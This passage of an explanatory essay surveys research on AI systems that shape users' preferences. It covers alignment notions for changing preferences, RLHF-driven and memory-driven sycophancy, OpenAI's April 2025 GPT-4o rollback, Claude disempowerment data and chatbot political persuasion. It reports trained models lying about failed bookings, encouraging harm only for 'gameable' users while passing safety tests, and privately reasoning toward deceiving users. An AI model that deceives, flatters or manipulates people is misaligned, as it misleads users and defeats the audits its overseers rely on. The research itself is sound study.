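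In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He scores each step as follows:

| | Leave him alone | Expose him |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Exposure to conspiracy theories makes Bob a believer or keeps him one, and he recovers if the system leaves him alone. At the start, he wants the system never to expose him to them, even if he became a believer. As a believer, he wants it always to expose him, so no policy is best by both his initial preferences and his preferences as a believer.

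Carroll and colleagues argue that writing a single reward function that treats Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world doesn't settle which preferences to serve. Someone still has to decide from which point of view the function scores each step. Bob's view at that moment is the natural reading, but it is also one of the disputed answers.

### The ten sessions under three judges

In the ten-session example, the user would watch calm videos for 10 minutes a session throughout. Her taste for angry ones, if the feed keeps showing them, grows from 6 minutes to 16. If minutes stand for reward, the two feeds score as follows:

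| Whose preferences count | Calm feed | Angry feed |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | 100 | 130 |
| Her initial ones | 100 | 60 |
| Her final ones | 100 | 160 |

As before, her initial tastes count every angry session as 6 minutes. Her final tastes count every one as 16, including the first, which she watched for only 6. Two of the three standards favour the angry feed, and the strongest support comes from her final tastes, which the feed has changed most.

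One compromise is to give weight to both the user's initial and final tastes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites Richard Pettigrew's view that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. If her initial tastes get weight w and her final tastes get the rest, the angry feed scores 60w + 160(1 − w), which is more than 100 whenever w is below 0.6. The developer still needs a reason from outside the calculation to set w at 0.7 rather than 0.5.

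### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose preferences count. Three more of their examples show where these notions conflict. In the first, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could push him into it, but he would then hate the life. In the second, a news reader enjoys clickbait at first but then becomes disillusioned with the whole site. In the third, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired.

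This is the best policy in each of these four examples under seven of the notions, if everyone begins in their original state of mind:

| What counts | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Expose | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge |
| Final preferences | Expose | Push, then stop at the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial preferences | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
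| Preferences the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| The next step only | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Only what every possible self accepts | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Serving people's preferences at each moment can give a system an incentive to change those preferences, even though the approach sounds respectful. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this, because each click comes from the user as she is then. In Bob's case, the first exposure loses 100 points and each later one earns 100. Three steps of exposure total 100 points, against 30 for leaving him alone, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general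 result for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

Adding up the numbers can justify converting Bob only if the original Bob and the converted Bob score on the same scale. The original Bob could block the conversion by reporting a loss of 1,000 rather than 100. The converted Bob could then report a bigger gain, and so on without end.

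Judging by final preferences is appealing because people often understand what they wanted only afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual training of assistants resembles this approach, because raters judge answers after reading them. But this notion ignores people's earlier objections. A system with only one step to plan would convert Bob, because Bob, looking back after his conversion, gives the exposure 100 points. For Derek, the best policy under this notion keeps him in a life he hates until the last step and then releases him, so that he admires poets again when he looks back.

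If only initial preferences count, the system has a reason to stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developer has fitted it to a user, Charlie, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging them even if he would have come to question them, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". The system may also change people, though it might seem to have no reason to, because Derek's initial ambition is best served by making him into someone who no longer shares it.

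A developer can reduce the lock-in by using the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing, as in the "natural" baseline from the earlier work on penalties. Charlie could then outgrow his habits, but the chatbot would get no credit for helping him do it sooner. Derek would stay ambitious without the system, so it would still push him. The stricter version in the fifth row serves people's preferences at each moment but permits only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would have anyway. This prevents unwanted influence, but it would also prevent a tutor from getting a pupil to like algebra.

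Planning only one step ahead prevents some slow manipulation but makes the system less capable and unable to account for slow damage. Such a system serves the news reader clickbait because it ignores the disillusionment that comes later. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly to avoid this.

The table leaves out one notion, which is to pick a single state of mind, perhaps a calm and well-informed one, and serve only the preferences a person has in that state. The result for each example depends on which state the developer picks, and the developer wanted to find out which state should take priority.

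The last row is the researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). A policy may influence the person's preferences, but it qualifies only if its expected total is at least as high as that of doing nothing when evaluated under each θ the person could reach. Among the policies that qualify, the system chooses one that no other improves on for one θ without doing worse for another.

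In the ten-session example, the veto preserves whichever feed is the default. If the default is calm, even one angry session is ruled out, because by her initial tastes it is worth 6 minutes rather than 10. If the default is angry, even one calm session is ruled out, because by the tastes she would end up with, it is worth 10 minutes rather than 16. A feed also has no obvious "do nothing" setting. For the news reader, Carroll and colleagues used what a site ranked by upvotes would show as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

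They conclude that each notion either allows influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. Developers will have to trade off building systems that do little against judging which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help their friends without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Identical numbers, different verdicts

Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row of the table because Carroll and colleagues gave the two examples the same mathematics. Diana's nudge has the same scores and the same effects on her as Bob's exposure has on him. Many people would want to protect Bob but would think that the nudge does Diana good, though some would say that her refusal should be respected even when she is tired. If it is right to protect Bob and also right to nudge Diana, no formula that uses only scores and probabilities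 can give the right answer for both.

This is a strong argument against looking for a better formula of the same kind, but a weaker one against there being any criterion at all. The model records that an action changed someone's mind, but not how. It leaves out whether the system lied to Bob, and whether Diana signed up for a trainer because she knew she would be lazy in the evenings. A description that included those facts could separate the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards.

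They also point out that their reward functions score events in the world, not changes in a person's state of mind, so the functions can reflect a person's wish not to be changed in a certain way only indirectly. Christman's test of autonomy needs that information because it depends on whether the person would have resisted the change.

### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD will often end in inaction, since doing nothing always qualifies. In their view, AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so alignment should mean governing how preferences develop. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments, and abstract values. Their model tracks beliefs separately from preferences. It also separates the algorithm's behavior from the interface's design, which would help an investigator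 determine whether the algorithm or the interface changed a user.

The system then tries to increase the person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, such as long hours worked for a family one never sees, stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she does not regret the course of events by more than a set amount.
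- Bounded influence: her preferences do not move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline system.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that feed her preferences are not expected to grow.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Requiring reflective endorsement has the same problem as serving final preferences. The woman in the feed case likes her clips, so a feed that changed her taste would meet the requirement.

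Bounded influence limits how much a person changes, regardless of what the change is. Over the ten sessions, the gap between her taste for angry videos and what it would have been with the calm feed is 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes in the first five and 10 minutes in each of the rest, for a total of 70. A limit of 70 would allow the whole shift and a limit of 69 would not, and Kanwal and Tran don't specify the number. If a music service raised someone's taste for Bach by the same amounts, that would count equally against the limit. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit meant to control the speed of change, but their definition caps the size of the gap at any one time, so a sudden jump of 10 minutes would pass whenever a slow drift of 10 minutes did.

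Epistemic integrity comes closest to a criterion of legitimate change, because it relies on evidence about the world and not on anyone's preferences. This constraint would weigh against the assistant that strengthens a man's unfounded belief that his family is against him. It helps less with the other test cases, because the angry clips may all be accurate and most of the campaign chatbot's facts were accurate. One could argue, though, that the voter's ignorance of who paid for the chatbot is a factual gap that matters. Kanwal and Tran also limit the constraint to factual error, excluding moral disagreement.

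For everything else, they openly assume a criterion. They write that once a model includes changes in preferences, alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They also accept that comparing people with how they would have developed on their own is the wrong test when that development already includes addiction or violence.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

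Lock-in could affect whole societies as well as individuals. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, while the values that suited their society slowly changed. Four forces move each person's values: small random changes, the views of her social contacts, what her surroundings reward, and her assistant's estimate of what she has valued so far. The assistant updates that estimate as she changes, but with a delay, so it pulls her towards her past values.

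The researchers derive that a person without social contacts ends up (1 + α/λ)/w steps behind the drift, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from her surroundings. With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if no assistant pulled on her. In this model, a stronger pull always increases the lag, and faster updating reduces it.

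A user may not notice that she has fallen behind, because in the model people use an assistant more when it matches their own values, whether or not those values fit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and sycophancy makes it worse by hiding the assistant's mistakes about her. If institutions follow public opinion, they adapt more slowly too. The proposed remedy is an assistant that influences its user less and updates faster when she falls behind.

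But calling people "behind" assumes that society is moving in the right direction. The simulation defines the best values as those that fit current conditions, so anyone who keeps older values does worse by definition. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the model doesn't distinguish healthy change from harmful change. If human rights protections were eroding, they note, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them. The work is still useful as a warning that serving people's past preferences is not a neutral choice.

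### Norms for a role

A more radical proposal is to stop treating preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, and that a system should follow norms suited to its social role rather than preferences. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. For example, a rater who compares two answers for helpfulness or truthfulness is judging how well each meets a standard, and may have no personal use for either.

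They allow that some changes of preference are easy to deal with. If someone changes her mind because she has learned something, a system can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. That doesn't help when her values themselves change, whether by drift, by deliberate effort or because she has adapted to an addictive environment, since her new preferences are then no better informed than her old ones. The feed user might say that she discovered an interest in politics. Her new taste is better informed than her old one if she is right, but not if the feed created the interest, and her viewing log would look much the same either way.

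Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal general-purpose assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When the options are hard to compare, it helps her choose rather than choosing for her. It respects the values behind her requests and other people, so it might try to talk her out of harming someone in anger. It also lets her values change through "normatively acceptable forms" of exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them.

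The phrase "normatively acceptable" means that this ideal also presupposes a criterion, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate change. But a role supplies some of what the dynamic-reward model leaves out. A personal trainer's job includes urging on a reluctant client who hired the trainer for that purpose, but nobody gave the system in Bob's example the job of converting him. Role norms can therefore distinguish Bob's case from Diana's even though their numbers are the same. Role norms also describe conduct, which a developer can train for and test before release without first working out anyone's true preferences.

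The approach works best where people already agree on what a role requires. Most people have some idea of what a good assistant or tutor does. But a video feed might be an entertainer, a newspaper editor or a shop window, and moving a viewer from cooking to angry politics may be acceptable in one role but a failure in another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the norms. This is a procedure for reaching a criterion, and the result would depend on who takes part. Companies that profit when their users' tastes change have a stake, and so do users whose tastes have already changed.

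## Assistants trained on their users' approval

Developers train assistants partly on what people like. Most people would expect a good assistant to tell them when they are wrong, but they often dislike hearing it.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time. A reward model trained to predict raters' choices will score that answer about 0.2 points higher, because 1/(1 + e^−0.2) is about 0.55. The developer then trains the assistant to score highly, not to match the raters' proportions. An assistant that always gave the higher-scoring answer would agree with the user every time, even though raters only slightly preferred agreement.

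Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(g/β), where g is the gap between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If the agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, its odds rise about sevenfold, so an assistant that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88 percent of the time afterward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then amplifies the behaviour (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). It proposes a constraint that stops agreement from rising during training but otherwise keeps the assistant as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

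How much raters favour agreement depends on who they are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three public datasets of human comparisons by how much they validated the user. The figures below show, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more validating answer minus how often they preferred the less validating one.

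| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for validation came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual account, that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter, is too broad. But Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three to an assistant that learns from its own users, has by far the largest gap where people most needed correcting. The two answers compared in Chatbot Arena usually came from different models, so they also differed in other ways.

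Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. The same researchers trained some versions of a small model with judges instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy, and others with judges instructed to play those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

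### What memory adds

An assistant with memory may start a new conversation from a note that the user believes his family is against him. Without memory, it would have a fresh chance to judge that claim on its merits. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it memory-induced sycophancy when a stored belief or trait influences an answer that should not depend on it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. So neither the length of the context nor a match with the user's views alone explains the effect.

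How a product stores memories also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with three memory systems than with models that reread the earlier chat. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, possibly because a short note keeps what the user believes and drops the doubts around it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were generally associated with more agreement, but they did not increase it in Llama 4 Scout, and context about the user did not increase it in GPT 5.1.

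### A model that singled out 2 percent of its users

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but a user who rates her own conversation has just told the assistant about herself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on such ratings could produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

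Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user being able to see it, and the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and, in therapy conversations, to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement.

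This is not very surprising, since the researchers had built users who rewarded these replies. They then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a few rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2 percent of users were "gameable", the model learned to encourage those few and advise everyone else properly. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98 percent, so it earned the most reward by telling the two groups apart. It could do this because the users' background descriptions implied that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted without that particular cue.

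Each therapy conversation was only one reply long. Training a recommender to optimize only one step ahead removes some of its incentive to change people, but in these conversations a single reply was enough to create that incentive.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling, in one case by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

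Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model's scores matched those of the original model. An auditor who asked this model ordinary questions would not have noticed anything wrong.

The experiment involved no real people, and its models were small even by 2024 standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. It therefore doesn't show how often commercial assistants behave like this. But it does mean that a good average rating or a clean result on a general test can't rule out this behavior.

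### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a related problem with hundreds of millions of real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was too agreeable. The company published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

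The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the details. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which include whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it generally.

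OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it replied with sayings that praised hunger.

OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who compared the new model with the old one seemed to like it. But this comparison measured users' approval, which the model had been partly trained on, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

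By Sunday 27 April OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its response also included more personalisation, with a choice of default personalities, which lets users ask for a blunter assistant but also for a more flattering one.

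OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects. The accounts also don't cover what happened to people who acted on the model's advice during those few days.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single exchange with an assistant can affect users. The researchers first found that, across 11 models, assistants endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

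Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a model that the researchers had set up to endorse or disapprove of their behaviour. Afterwards, everyone rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things. The table gives the average rating with the agreeable model minus the average with the disapproving one.

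| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants who received agreement felt 25 percent more strongly that they were right, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, than those who received disapproving replies. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75 percent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received agreement. One possible reason is that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

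Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, trusted the model more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return. Many described the model as objective or fair. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person reduced their trust in the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. A law that only required assistants to identify themselves as AI would not address this kind of influence.

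The comparison had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite. The live study also had no outside verdict on who was in the right, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so the study can't show how many quarrels lasted longer as a result.

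### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic at the time. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and classify the conversations.

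They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's values, they mostly counted conversations with the potential for this harm, including those where the assistant confirmed a delusion, a user handed over moral judgement, or the assistant scripted a personal decision from start to finish.

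Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

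In one group of severe cases, which closely resembles the assistant case, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were targeting them, and asked things like "am I crazy?" Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the stories grew over dozens of exchanges. In most conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the beliefs came from the user rather than the assistant. Users asked for validation, received it and built on it.

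The researchers also examined how people felt about such exchanges, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values or judgement, often by sending a message that the assistant had drafted, and had come to regret it. The ratings therefore reflected mainly the harm that people had already recognised, since someone who still believes something false has no reason to mark the assistant down for it.

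Anthropic's training signal favored disempowering answers less than its users did. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Selecting answers this way did not substantially raise or lower the rate of disempowering answers.

This evidence all comes from one company's product. The classifiers make mistakes, the ratings cover whole conversations, and people who leave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may not be typical users. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

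In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her adult son's delusion that she was plotting against him. The son had killed her and himself. Other adults have sued OpenAI over delusions that they say ChatGPT encouraged. It will be hard to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, because a person who is already becoming ill may seek out agreement wherever he can get it. However, the ratings data suggest that a user's satisfaction with the conversations would be poor evidence for the defence.

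### Developers' rules and a new incentive

Both companies have published rules against this behaviour. OpenAI says that its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The rule did not prevent the April update because no release test checked for sycophancy. Anthropic's equivalent is a document called Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), guidance under the constitution should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy. The company adds that these principles are more nuanced than avoiding sycophancy, and that it has only begun to monitor them.

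It has made measurable progress on sycophancy itself. An automated grader reviewed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives, and found Claude sycophantic in 9 percent. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships (25 percent) and spirituality (38 percent). Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9 percent where they didn't.

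Anthropic then invented relationship problems that reproduced this pressure, had Claude write two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the constitution. It tested the resulting models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, with the earlier replies presented as their own. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not credit the whole improvement to the new training. Still, the results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy by grading answers against a written standard instead of asking users whether they liked the answers.

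Whether they will keep doing so depends partly on how they earn money. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem, since people prefer and return to agreeable assistants, and suggest that regulators require behavioural audits before release. Advertising strengthens that concern. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, saying that it would label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what the assistant says. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, a company that sells advertising earns more when people talk to its assistant for longer. It therefore has the same commercial reason to value engagement as a company that runs a video feed, but its product is an assistant that many people confide in.

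### Is it paternalistic to discount approval?

People often approve of influence that harms them, so their approval doesn't prove that the influence was legitimate. One objection is that this view is paternalistic, because a rating is a person's own judgment of what helped her, and a developer who discounts it substitutes someone else's.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives grounds for such a reply. Gârbacea argues that assistants trained on averaged ratings impose the majority's norms on everyone, while those that learn from each person respect people's freedom to define their own values. A grieving man may want comfort, and a developer in California has no obvious standing to decide that he needs a frank review of his mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also take the worry seriously. The high ratings they found might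 reflect a robust human desire to defer, and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. The researchers warn that an assistant that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even if this is well meant.

In the experiment with simulated users, Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason privately before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and its reasoning quite often favoured deceiving users for their own benefit. Such reasoning may not reveal what produces a reply, but a developer can't make an assistant safe just by telling it to do what is best for people.

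The charge of paternalism is strong against an assistant that lectures people or refuses to help with their choices, but much weaker against one that declines to confirm something it has no good reason to believe. Suppose the man in the assistant case says that his sister's unanswered message proves there is a plot, and the assistant replies that she may just be busy. He keeps all his options, since he can argue, ignore the reply or close the app. He has only failed to get agreement, and we would not call a friend paternalistic for disagreeing with him.

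The objection also overstates what a thumbs-up shows, which is only that he liked a reply. Nobody asked him whether he wanted to spend the next month growing more suspicious of his family, and by the time he rates the later conversations, he is judging them partly by the belief that the earlier ones strengthened. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can lead to manipulation and lock-in, and would keep it within safety limits that apply to everyone. Users' ratings can't determine those limits, because they exist for cases where the ratings are misleading.

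Ratings remain good evidence about tone, length and detail, which users can usually judge best themselves. To check for deeper influence, a developer could ask people at the start how much disagreement they want, then show them some weeks later how their views have changed and ask whether they are content with that. This would be a workable version of Christman's question about whether someone would have resisted a change if she had paid attention to it. It would protect people who are thinking clearly when they first answer, but a man who already suspects his family would probably choose the most supportive setting.

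## Chatbots that change political views

Assistants trained on approval tend to leave people's beliefs as they are or strengthen them. A chatbot can also argue against what someone believes, and since 2024 researchers have run large experiments to measure how much this changes people's minds. Typically, participants rate a belief, a policy or a candidate from 0 to 100, exchange text messages with a chatbot for about ten minutes, and then rate it again. In most experiments, a control group chats about something unrelated.

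### From conspiracy theories to candidates

Early work used conversations with chatbots to correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and had GPT-4 Turbo respond to their evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

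*Science* later issued an expression of concern (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*) because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. The corrected analysis, released in September 2026, covers 2,044 people and gives essentially the same result. The method has also worked on a more political belief. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), it reduced the confidence of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election.

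*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in which Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, some 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *Studies* (The Star, 2025) reports that roughly one in ten participants in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared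 with one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the US effect remained after a month.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. A conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all set-ups. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of the initial change.

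### Facts, training and personal details

Because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the models and instructions at random, they could estimate how much each feature added:

| Feature | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, openly available models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
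| Ten times as much computation in the original training | 1.6 |
| Giving the chatbot information about the user | 0.4 |

The persuasion training used a reward model, much like the ones developers train on approval, that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a sponsor would not need a leading company's cooperation. Developers' ordinary training also mattered a good deal. Two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

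Personalisation contributed little, despite how much people worry about it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Some techniques from political psychology even backfired. Chatbots told to recast an issue in terms of the listener's moral values were less persuasive than chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could.

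The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims. Each additional checkable claim, true or false, was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen and researched the issues. The chatbots beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

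### More claims, more of them wrong

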